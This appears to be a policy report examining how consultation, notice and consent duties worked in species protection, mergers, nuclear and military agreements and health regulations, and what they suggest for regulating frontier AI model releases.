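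Some critics say consultation rarely stops projects. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Only 6,829 reached the formal stage, and two ended with a finding that a project would jeopardise a species or damage critical habitat. Neither finding stopped a project or led to extensive changes.

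These numbers refute the common complaint that the Act routinely blocks development. They are less conclusive about whether consultation protects wildlife, because an agency that expects a bad opinion can move a road or change a construction schedule before the biologists write one. A later study by Malcom, Li and Megan Evans compared agencies' own assessments with those of the National Marine Fisheries Service from 2000 to 2017. The two disagreed in 21 per cent of consultations, and in most of those the agency had underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, the agency expected no harm to a species whose survival the Service's biologists thought the project would jeopardise. Independent expert review therefore mattered in a small number of serious cases, and counts of blocked projects miss most of them.

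### How an AI release differs

The FTC and the Justice Department sort through about 2,000 deals a year to find the few that need close review. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an agency could examine every major release. A public release without notice would be hard to hide, but outsiders may not notice when a developer gives a model to selected partners or uses it internally, just as they may not notice gun-jumping in a merger. With so few developers, each would also have more influence over the agency, and courts would get fewer cases in which to settle what the rule means.

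Merger penalties would be too small to deter some AI developers from releasing a model early. The developer in the earlier example would lose $10 million by waiting 30 days, or about $333,000 a day, which is more than six times the maximum daily fine under the HSR Act. It would save money by releasing the model immediately and paying the fine for all 30 days. The FRONTIER Act proposes a maximum of $1 million a day, or $30 million for 30 days, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of being fined that amount were above one in three.

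Delays matter more for AI than for mergers or chemicals. Companies often negotiate a merger for months, and the business they are buying will usually still be valuable after another 30 days. A chemical can sell for decades. Two-thirds of the chemicals in the industry's longer queue had waited more than a year, and competitors would probably overtake a frontier model in that time. A consent requirement with delays like the EPA's would effectively ban many models that no official had found anything wrong with. If the law instead let developers go ahead when the agency hadn't responded within 30 days, an overworked agency would miss dangerous models, as the EPA may have missed dangerous chemicals before 2016.

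Experts are scarce in all these fields, and CAISI has little money to hire them. Merger officials can at least start from documents in which executives explain their plans, and an AI agency could likewise demand a developer's internal test results. The agency would need enough specialists to notice when a company had left something out, as KKR allegedly did.

Private lawsuits could make up for a passive agency, but only if outsiders learned of a breach in time. Opponents of a logging road can often read the plans years in advance, but an AI developer's rivals and customers may not learn about a model until the day it appears, when a 60-day notice before suing would be useless. Employees would know earlier, so protecting whistleblowers is more important for AI than for roads and dams.

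The greatest difference is what a court or agency can undo. The FTC could still make the oil companies sell the Utah business eight months after they signed their agreement, and a judge could stop the Idaho road before anyone built it. No order can recall published weights. For open-weight models, the most relevant precedent is therefore the Endangered Species Act's ban on irreversible commitments during consultation, which applies before the damage is done.

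## What happened when governments promised to consult each other about weapons and war?

Governments that promised to consult each other about weapons and war generally did so when they expected agreement. When they expected an objection, they hid the plan, defined the event that triggered the duty more narrowly, claimed there was no time to talk, replaced the text or stayed away from the meeting. None of the four commitments in the table set a penalty for a breach, and states, unlike companies, seldom face a court that can compel them. The consequences of a breach therefore depended on what the other side could withhold.

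| Commitment | Duty | Decision at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Consent | Use of the atomic bomb | Britain consented in 1945, then agreed to a replacement text without the veto in 1948 |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Consultation | Attack on Egypt, 1956 | Britain and France kept the plan secret |
| US-Japan notes, 1960 | Prior consultation | Nuclear-armed ships in Japanese ports | A secret record narrowed the trigger |
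| US-Japan notes, 1960 | Prior consultation | Combat missions from Japan to Korea | A secret minute made an exception for emergencies |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Consultation | Seizure of Crimea, 2014 | Russia did not attend |

### The British veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. The second article of their agreement reads, "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). Each government therefore had a veto over the other's use of the bomb.

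The two leaders returned to the subject in September 1944 and agreed that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. Someone in Washington misfiled the American copy of the agreement, apparently thinking it concerned naval equipment, and the British had to send a replacement in 1945.

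The Americans asked for Britain's consent before using the atomic bomb against Japan. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee overseeing the joint project, warned London that the Americans would soon need Britain's view. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later, before scientists had tested a bomb, Bundy and Makins (1945) recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* that both governments agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. Britain's consent was not limited to a particular target, so the Americans did not have to ask again before they bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

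Historians disagree about whether this consent was more than a formality. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes two older views. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew they were too weak to refuse and hoped their approval would win American cooperation after the war. Later historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argued that Churchill had his own reasons to agree, since he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

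Hymans objects that both views treat Britain as a single actor. Churchill refused to inform his full cabinet or the heads of the armed forces about the project. When Sir John Anderson, who ran the British side, asked him to tell more people, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Anderson himself had doubts about how the Americans would use the bomb. So did Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, who suggested to the US secretary of war that the Japanese get 48 hours' warning. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, assumed the Americans would propose some form of international control before using the weapon, but they did not.

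Hymans gives the best explanation of why no British objection reached Washington, though nobody can know whether an objection would have changed anything. The Americans had kept their promise, but the person entitled to refuse had made sure that hardly anyone could advise him to do so. A government notified about an AI model could waste its opportunity to object in the same way, if one official handles the notice and keeps it from the specialists.

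### How Britain lost the veto

The agreement was so secret that few people outside the two leaders' circles felt bound by it. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that the agreement could not be shown to members during the war, so "the question of ratification did not arise" in either country (Hansard (1954)). Most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which severely restricted sharing atomic information with other countries.

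A second promise had already led to a dispute over its meaning. In November 1945 President Harry Truman, the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee then asked for help with the plants Britain planned to build. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him they meant anything more. Attlee could not show that Truman was wrong because the statement did not define cooperation.

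By November 1947 two influential senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, had learned of the British veto and wanted it removed. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records their meeting with Robert Lovett, the State Department official in charge of the talks with Britain. Vandenberg said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett did not achieve his aims. The British economy badly needed that aid.

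On 7 January 1948, the negotiators finished a new text that declared earlier atomic agreements between the governments "null and of no effect", with a few exceptions, none of which concerned the use of the bomb, according to the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952). They recorded the text in the minutes of a committee meeting. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett told Congress that this form avoided the need for Senate approval. He also said the old clause on using the bomb had "appeared to bind this country to consult" Britain, although it required Britain's consent.

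Besides giving up the veto, Britain agreed to let the United States have all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years and to run down most of its own stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine areas. Lovett considered that exchange "heavily loaded in our favor", and Arneson later acknowledged that American officials shared less than the British wanted.

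Britain agreed to the new text, so this was not a breach. But a consent requirement offers little lasting protection if its holder depends on the other side for money and can be pressed to sign it away. The holder can also give it up without much pressure. CAISI's early agreements with developers were informal in the same way, and officials have already renegotiated them.

### Attlee asks for a written promise

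On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving back UN forces in Korea, Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington, and while he was there, on 6 December, a member of Parliament demanded an explicit assurance that Britain had a right to be consulted each time the bomb was used, "because we had that right in 1943" (Hansard (1950)). The minister could say only that, in Attlee's view, the countries fighting in Korea should consult before any such action.

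American officials had advised Truman to make no commitment that restricted the United States. On 7 December, however, he told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb "without consulting with the United Kingdom", according to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950). Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it.

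Truman's promise to consult Britain lasted about a day. Shortly after noon on 8 December, he left the meeting to discuss the wording of the joint statement with his advisers. Lovett, by then deputy defence secretary, reminded him how much the old British veto had disturbed Congress. An aide drafted two sentences to replace what Truman had said. In the published version, from the Truman Library (1950), the president expressed only a "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

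The two governments then disagreed about the minutes. The British had recorded Truman's original promise, but the Americans wanted it deleted because he had later corrected himself. According to a note attached to Jessup's memorandum, the British kept the passage in their own files but removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington. Canada had also wanted consultation but received the weaker wording on 11 December (University of Toronto Libraries' *Arneson to Ignatieff*).

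Nobody used the bomb in Korea, so the assurance to Britain was never tested. Its immediate effect was political trouble for Attlee. When he reported to Parliament, Churchill, then leader of the opposition, complained that Attlee had added little to the joint statement (Hansard (1950)). Churchill asked Truman for permission to publish the Quebec Agreement, but Truman refused in March 1951 because he thought it would mislead people about the current arrangements, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 22 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Churchill finally published the text in 1954, when he was prime minister again. A member of his own party then asked whether Britain's finger was "no longer on the safety catch" (Hansard (1954)).

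Another member asked whether the agreement had covered the hydrogen bomb, which did not exist in 1943. Churchill said he would have applied it to the new weapon if it had still been in force (Hansard (1954)). The text did not settle the point, and an American president could have argued that the agreement did not apply.

Britain did keep a say over American bombers' use of bases in Britain. In January 1952 the two governments stated that using these bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". An American study that June on how the president should decide to use atomic weapons listed the governments "whose consent is required before their bases can be used" among those he might need to approach. The wording of the January statement was hardly stronger than that of other promises of the period, but the Americans needed British airfields.

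### Suez and the secret plan

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 created NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and their European partners. Under Article 4, members "will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them," the territory, political independence or security of a member is threatened. A single member can therefore start a consultation. But the article does not clearly require a member to announce its own plan to attack a country outside the alliance.

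In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, whose largest shareholders were the British government and French investors. President Dwight Eisenhower repeatedly warned the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, against using force. Between 22 and 24 October, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and signed a plan under which Israel would attack Egypt on 29 October. The next day Britain and France would demand that both sides withdraw from the canal and that Egypt accept a temporary occupation, and would attack Egypt if it refused.

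The three governments followed the plan. Britain and France had agreed on their demand to Egypt six days before they issued it, but they gave Egypt 12 hours to answer, which made the crisis look sudden. In those six days, Eden sent officials back to Paris to ask the French to destroy their copy of the plan. Eisenhower told Americans on 31 October that the United States was "not consulted in any way about any phase of these actions".

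Whether this broke the treaty is debatable. NATO (1963), a study by the alliance's own staff, notes that Article 4 has no geographical limit, so a crisis in Egypt could fall within it. But no member can ask for talks about a plan it has not heard of. Members had also accepted a broader expectation in 1954, when their ministers recommended that governments bear in mind the desirability of telling the alliance's council about developments that concerned other members. But this was only a recommendation, and the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had qualified it by arguing that in a sudden emergency acting was more important than discussing.

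Britain and France had a clearer obligation under a 1950 declaration with the United States. The three governments had said they would act at once if they found a Middle Eastern state preparing to violate its neighbours' frontiers or armistice lines. At Sèvres, Britain and France helped to plan such a violation and hid it from the United States.

Secrecy let them start the operation but did not protect them from the reaction. Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80 and needed reserves of dollars and gold to keep it there. As investors sold pounds, the reserves fell by about $280 million in November, roughly an eighth of the total. Britain wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the United States, the fund's largest member, would not support a loan while the operation continued. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies after the fighting closed the canal.

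Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, with its troops holding only part of the canal. The Americans kept up the pressure until Britain announced on 3 December that its troops would leave. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion in support. France, which had arranged its own IMF credit before the attack, was less exposed but could not continue alone. Eden resigned in January 1957.

The United States was punishing the attack more than the failure to consult, and it would probably have opposed the invasion even if Eden had announced it in advance. So the case does not show that breaching a duty to consult brings heavy penalties by itself. But consultation could have helped Britain, because Eden would have learned in October, before he committed troops or put the pound at risk, that Washington would refuse to help.

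### NATO tries to define consultation

NATO had already asked three foreign ministers, Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway, to suggest how members could improve their non-military cooperation. They wrote most of their report in September 1956, and the alliance approved it on 13 December, while British troops were still leaving Egypt (NATO, *Text of the Report of the Committee of Three on Non-Military Cooperation*, 1956).

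The ministers said that consultation meant more than telling the council about a decision already taken or seeking support for it. Members should discuss a problem early, "before national positions become fixed", according to the report's text on NATO's website. Governments should not adopt firm policies on matters that significantly affected the alliance without adequate advance consultation, unless circumstances made consultation "obviously and demonstrably impossible".

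That exception is narrower than the one Dulles had claimed in 1954. A government would have to show that it could not consult, rather than just say that it was in a hurry. Britain and France could not have met this test at Suez, because they had six days between signing their plan and issuing the ultimatum. But the report named no one to judge such claims and set no consequence for false ones. Members who departed from an agreed position only had to explain themselves to the council.

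Ministers welcomed the report. Dulles called it a "careful, scholarly, wise work" and then offered reservations, according to Time. By 1963, NATO's staff had found that governments had followed the recommendations unevenly and had rarely consulted each other on some important subjects, including the European Common Market countries' negotiations about their future political and military relations. The staff acknowledged that lack of time, secrecy and differences in power sometimes made consultation hard, and noted that members had never defined the "common interest" that was supposed to bring a subject before the council.

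The study also found that some smaller members wanted the great powers to tell them more but would not give their own opinions when asked. NATO officials called this *le refus d'opinion*. A government that consults and hears nothing back has no reason to change its plan, and it can later say that nobody objected.

### Japan and the ships that did not count

The United States and Japan signed a new security treaty on 19 January 1960. Many Japanese feared that American bases would draw them into a nuclear war, so the two governments exchanged public notes on consultation. The notes required "prior consultation with the Government of Japan" on "major changes in the deployment into Japan" of American forces, "major changes in their equipment", and the use of Japanese bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan.

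Both governments understood "a major change in equipment" to include bringing in nuclear weapons. In a joint statement the same day, Eisenhower assured Japanese Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi that the United States did not intend to act against Japan's wishes on matters requiring consultation. This assurance sounded to the Japanese public as if it gave Japan a veto.

But the American ambassador and the Japanese foreign minister had initialled a secret record on 6 January stating that prior consultation would not affect existing procedures for American warships entering Japanese waters and ports. American ships had carried nuclear weapons into those ports before 1960, and Washington interpreted the record as allowing them to keep doing so.

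The Japanese government told its parliament that a visit to a Japanese port by a ship carrying nuclear weapons would require prior consultation. The United States thought consultation was necessary only if it wanted to place nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, so a nuclear-armed destroyer that stopped at a port for five days would be only passing through. In April 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, explained this interpretation to the Japanese foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, who did not dispute it. When members of parliament asked about nuclear weapons on visiting ships, ministers continued to answer that there could be none, because the United States had not asked for consultation.

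Evidence against this answer accumulated. In December 1965 a plane carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off the American carrier *Ticonderoga* and sank in the Pacific. The public did not learn until 1989 that the ship had been on its way to Yokosuka, near Tokyo. A retired American admiral, Gene La Rocque, told Congress in 1974 that ships carrying nuclear weapons did not unload them before entering foreign ports such as Japan's. Reischauer said much the same to a Japanese newspaper in 1981.

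A new Japanese government took office in September 2009, and its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry. Ministry officials searched the files, and a panel of scholars under the historian Shinichi Kitaoka assessed what they found. In March 2010, the panel concluded that the two governments had read the 1960 record differently, and that both had come to know this but left the matter vague because it was politically convenient. It called this a tacit agreement and a secret pact "in a broad sense". The panel also criticised the government's explanations to the public as dishonest, while asking readers to consider the pressures of the Cold War and the strength of anti-nuclear feeling in Japan. Some important documents were missing, so parts of what happened remain uncertain.

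The panel was more definite about a second secret minute from 1960, which it found to be a secret pact in the strict sense. The minute allowed American forces to fly combat missions from Japan without prior consultation if an attack on UN forces in South Korea required an immediate response. The two governments had agreed in advance to an emergency exception for the war in which Japan was most likely to want to be consulted.

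The United States gave up almost nothing under the arrangement. It kept its bases, and the Japanese government says no prior consultation under the notes has ever taken place. Japan's leaders lost credibility when the truth came out. Nuclear-armed visits became much less likely after 1991, when President George H. W. Bush, for unrelated reasons, ordered tactical nuclear weapons removed from American surface ships and attack submarines.

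Consultation failed in Japan because the public knew about the duty to consult but not the definition that determined when it applied. The unpublished American framework for reviewing frontier models has a similar weakness.

### Ukraine calls a meeting

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in return to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. The sixth paragraph adds that the four states "will consult in the event a situation arises" that raises a question about these commitments.

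Such a situation arose in late February 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia began seizing Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula. Ukraine asked for consultations. On 5 March its acting foreign minister, Andrii Deshchytsia, met the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the British foreign secretary, William Hague, in Paris. They had invited Russia, but its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend, although he was in Paris that day for other talks and saw Kerry.

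President Vladimir Putin had offered a justification the day before, suggesting that the change of power in Kyiv in February might have created a new state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. This argument is very weak, because a change of government does not normally release other states from their agreements with a country, and Ukraine's new leaders had taken over the same country with the same borders. Even if Russia had honestly doubted whether the memorandum still applied, the parties had agreed in the sixth paragraph to discuss such questions.

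The memorandum did not say who could call a meeting, how soon it must take place, or what the others could do if one party stayed away. The three states that came could only condemn Russia's conduct and ask it to talk. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Western governments imposed sanctions and suspended Russia from the G8, a group of large economies, because it had seized territory, not because it had missed the meeting.

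On 19 February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the parties, without success, and would now try a fourth time. Russia invaded the rest of the country five days later.

A meeting would hardly have changed Russia's mind when it was willing to seize its neighbour's territory, and a stricter consultation clause would not have made it attend, so it would be unfair to blame the clause for the war. Britain and the United States did meet Ukraine as they had promised. But Ukraine had given up its warheads before the consultation was due, so it had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke its promise to consult.

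### Poland uses Article 4

Consultation can also work much as the drafters intended. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and other NATO aircraft shot some down. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4, and NATO's council met the next day.

Poland could not have consulted first, because the drones were already overhead. It acted on the immediate danger and consulted its allies on the longer-term response within hours, which is how an exception for urgency should work. On 12 September NATO announced a new operation, Eastern Sentry, to strengthen air defences along its eastern border. Denmark, France and Germany were among the first to offer aircraft. The allies had discussed the problem before settling on a response, and they decided together.

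Poland could get talks quickly because NATO has had a permanent council since the 1950s, with ambassadors who can meet at short notice. The signatories of the Budapest Memorandum had no such body and had to arrange a meeting themselves. Article 4 also required only that Poland consider itself threatened, so nobody could delay the talks by disputing whether the condition for holding them had been met.

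Above all, Poland wanted help, so it had good reason to share what it knew and ask for a meeting. Eden, by contrast, had expected his ally to object.

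## What followed when states failed to give notice they owed?

States that failed to give a required notice usually faced complaints or an adverse ruling, but seldom a penalty. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, found such breaches in two cases, one about a pulp mill and one about foreign prisoners. The mill kept running, and Texas executed one of the prisoners. Russia and the United States have no court to enforce their nuclear agreements, yet they warn each other before testing long-range missiles.

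### A pulp mill on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, either country must inform a joint commission, CARU, before it approves works that could affect the river. CARU has up to 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If it thinks the plan might, or cannot agree, the first country must send its neighbour the details, including an environmental assessment. If the neighbour objects, the two have 180 days to negotiate, and then either can go to the ICJ. The treaty therefore combines duties to notify and consult with a standstill, which bars construction until the procedure has ended.

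Uruguay gave initial environmental approval to two mills, one planned by the Spanish company ENCE in October 2003 and one by the Finnish company Botnia in February 2005. It did not inform the commission before either approval, although the commission had asked for information several times. Argentina received the environmental assessments only after the approvals, according to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). In April 2005 Uruguay also let Botnia begin construction.

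Uruguay argued that the two foreign ministers had agreed in March 2004 on a different procedure. The judges found that Uruguay had not kept to this understanding, so it could not release Uruguay from the treaty's procedure. In April 2010 they held by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties.

Argentina wanted the court to order the Botnia mill dismantled and to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming. It got only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty. The treaty banned building only until negotiations failed, on 3 February 2006, and not during a later court case, so Uruguay could lawfully build from that day. The judges also found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. Since Uruguay was by then entitled to run the mill, they considered dismantling it an inappropriate remedy for the missing notice.

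The court's reasoning is consistent, but it leaves Argentina's main loss without a remedy. Notice would have given Argentina a chance to influence the mill's site and design before Uruguay approved them, and a declaration five years later could not restore that chance. For this reason, critics have called the court's separation of procedure from environmental harm artificial.

Argentina also sued too late to use the ban on building. It filed in May 2006, three months after the ban had ended, and in July the court refused to halt construction while it heard the case. The mill opened in November 2007. ENCE had abandoned its own project in September 2006, according to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, but no court had ordered it to. The judgment required both countries to keep cooperating through the commission, and later in 2010 they agreed to monitor the mill together.

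The same reasoning could help an AI developer that released a model during a 30-day standstill. If the early release was its only breach, a judge who heard the case on day 60 might find no continuing breach to stop.

### Foreign prisoners in American courts

Article 36 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who detain a foreigner to tell him without delay that he can have his country's consulate notified. The consulate can then help him find a lawyer. Telling him takes one sentence, but American police often forgot to do it or did not know they had to.

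In 2003 Mexico took the United States to the ICJ on behalf of more than 50 Mexicans on death row. In its *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the court found that American authorities had not informed 51 of them in time. It refused Mexico's request to annul the convictions, but told the United States to review and reconsider each case to see whether the missing notice had harmed the defence. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that the review had to take place even where state rules would normally prevent it.

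Those rules were the main obstacle for José Medellín, whom a Texas jury had convicted of a murder committed in 1993. He did not complain about the missing notice until after his trial and first appeal, and the Texas courts held that this was too late. A prisoner who has never heard of a right can hardly complain in time that nobody told him about it, so the rule protected Texas from the consequences of its own breach.

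President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the *Avena* judgment. His administration also withdrew the United States from the protocol that had let the ICJ hear such cases, which protected the country from similar lawsuits in future.

In March 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) ruled against Medellín in *Medellin v. Texas*, by a vote of six to three (McGuinness 2008). The majority accepted that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, but held that it did not bind a court in Texas. In the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that the government would act, not as an instruction to judges. The executive branch had always maintained that the relevant treaties did not create law enforceable in American courts. The Court added that Medellín could not be considered a party to *Avena* because he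 was an individual.

The majority also held that the president could not turn the judgment into domestic law by memorandum, which left the matter to Congress. Mexico's remedy under the UN Charter was to complain to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The dissenting judges objected that the Constitution already makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land".

Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, although the ICJ had ordered the United States in July to prevent the execution. Oklahoma's governor had spared another of the 51 prisoners, Osbaldo Torres, in 2004, citing the *Avena* ruling among his reasons. Compliance depended on whether officials chose to follow the judgment.

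An AI treaty could fail in the same way, because an American court could not order a developer to report a dangerous model unless the treaty or a statute made that duty part of domestic law.

### Reporting a disease outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Before 2007, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the World Health Organization (WHO). China had cases of a new disease, SARS, in November 2002 but did not report them until February 2003. WHO's members then agreed on much broader rules.

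A government must now notify WHO of any event that may become an international health emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations require notice if at least two of these four conditions hold: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would normally meet the first two.

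The 24 hours start when the government finishes its assessment. If doctors see the first cases on 1 March and the health ministry finishes its assessment on 20 March, the notice is due on 21 March. A ministry can therefore meet the deadline even after a long delay, which is more likely if local officials are afraid to report bad news.

WHO can follow up reports from journalists or doctors without waiting for a government's notice. It can ask the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 30 December 2019 the health authority in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from public sources, including the authority's website, and asked China for information on 1 January. China replied with details of 44 patients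 on 3 January.

At the request of WHO's members, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response examined these events. It reported in May 2021 that doctors in Wuhan had noticed the unusual cases quickly, but that the formal procedures for notification and declaring an emergency had been much too slow. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the panel thought it could have done so about a week earlier. The panel did not rule on whether China had broken the regulations.

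It also criticised the governments that received the warning, many of which waited to see what would happen and lost the month of February. An earlier notice from China would have given them more time, but their conduct suggests some would have wasted it.

Countries that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a suspension of flights from southern Africa the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon restricted travel too. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but WHO cannot punish a country that imposes them. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it was safer to wait for more evidence before reporting.

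Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but not for the United States, which had rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and set up a committee of member states that helps countries comply but cannot impose penalties. The deadline for giving notice is still 24 hours after the assessment. The panel had wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice, but governments adopted neither proposal.

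### Military exercises just below the limit

The Vienna Document is a set of rules on military openness, last updated in 2011 by 57 countries in Europe, North America and Central Asia. It is a political commitment, so no court can enforce it. A country must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise involving 9,000 or more troops. If 13,000 or more troops take part, it must also invite observers from all the other countries. Tanks and other heavy weapons have their own thresholds.

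In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their exercise Zapad, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates of the actual number ranged from about 40,000 to more than 100,000. Belarus invited some neighbouring countries to send visitors, but set the terms of the visits itself.

These figures differ partly because the Vienna Document counts the troops in a single exercise under a single command. A country can run five exercises of 12,000 troops at the same time, each with its own commander, and have 60,000 troops near a border without having to invite observers. With eight exercises of 8,000, it could have 64,000 troops there without having to give notice. Western governments regarded Zapad as one exercise that Russia had divided on paper.

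Governments can also get around the rules by holding surprise drills. If the troops get no warning, the government has to notify other countries only when the drill begins, and it need not invite observers unless the drill lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered a surprise drill of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day Russian soldiers seized the parliament building in Crimea.

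Other countries can request inspections, but each country has to accept only three a year, which is very few for a country the size of Russia. Western governments proposed lower thresholds and more inspections. Russia refused, saying it would not discuss new openness rules while NATO pursued a policy of containing it.

In February 2022 Ukraine used another part of the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border. Russia gave no satisfactory answer and didn't attend the meeting Ukraine then called. Russia and Belarus said their joint exercise in Belarus was below the limits. Days later, some of the troops there invaded Ukraine. Satellite photographs had already revealed the build-up, but without notice, foreign officers had little chance to see what the troops were preparing to do.

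The rules work better when a government wants others to see its exercise. In 2018 Norway hosted a NATO exercise with about 50,000 troops, gave notice of it and received Russian observers.

### Missile tests and nuclear forces

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They give the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. A 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of a major exercise with heavy bombers. The messages go through special centres that the two governments staff day and night.

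The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, added far more notices. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required the two governments to report changes in the location or status of these weapons. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notices, almost six a day. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Michigan Public (2026) that the total over the treaty's 15 years was more than 25,000, so nearly all of the notices came in the first 12 years.

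Inspectors could check some of the notices on site. Each missile had its own identification number, so if Russia reported that a particular missile had moved to another base, American inspectors could go there and look for it. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by early 2023. Most of the notices were mainly meant to help each side verify the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections", according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

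New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later Russia stopped sending notices under it. The United States kept sending its own until 1 June, then stopped too. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing flight data from missile tests.

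Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said these steps would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow, according to Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association, a research group. The United States offered to reverse the steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia never did. Withholding notices kept the United States from giving information without getting any in return, but it didn't restore the exchange.

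Both governments kept giving notice under the older agreements. On the day of Putin's speech, the Russian foreign ministry said Russia would continue launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The United States also continued them, and in June 2023 both governments were still giving notice of major exercises. Both said they would keep to New START's limits on weapons.

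New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States did not formally reply, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that the two governments had informally agreed to do so, RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

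Even then the launch notices continued. When Russia tested its Sarmat missile on 12 May, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires*. In August the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a commentary by a network of research institutes, said both countries were still carrying out the 1988 agreement. Russia's foreign ministry said the same month that it gave the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

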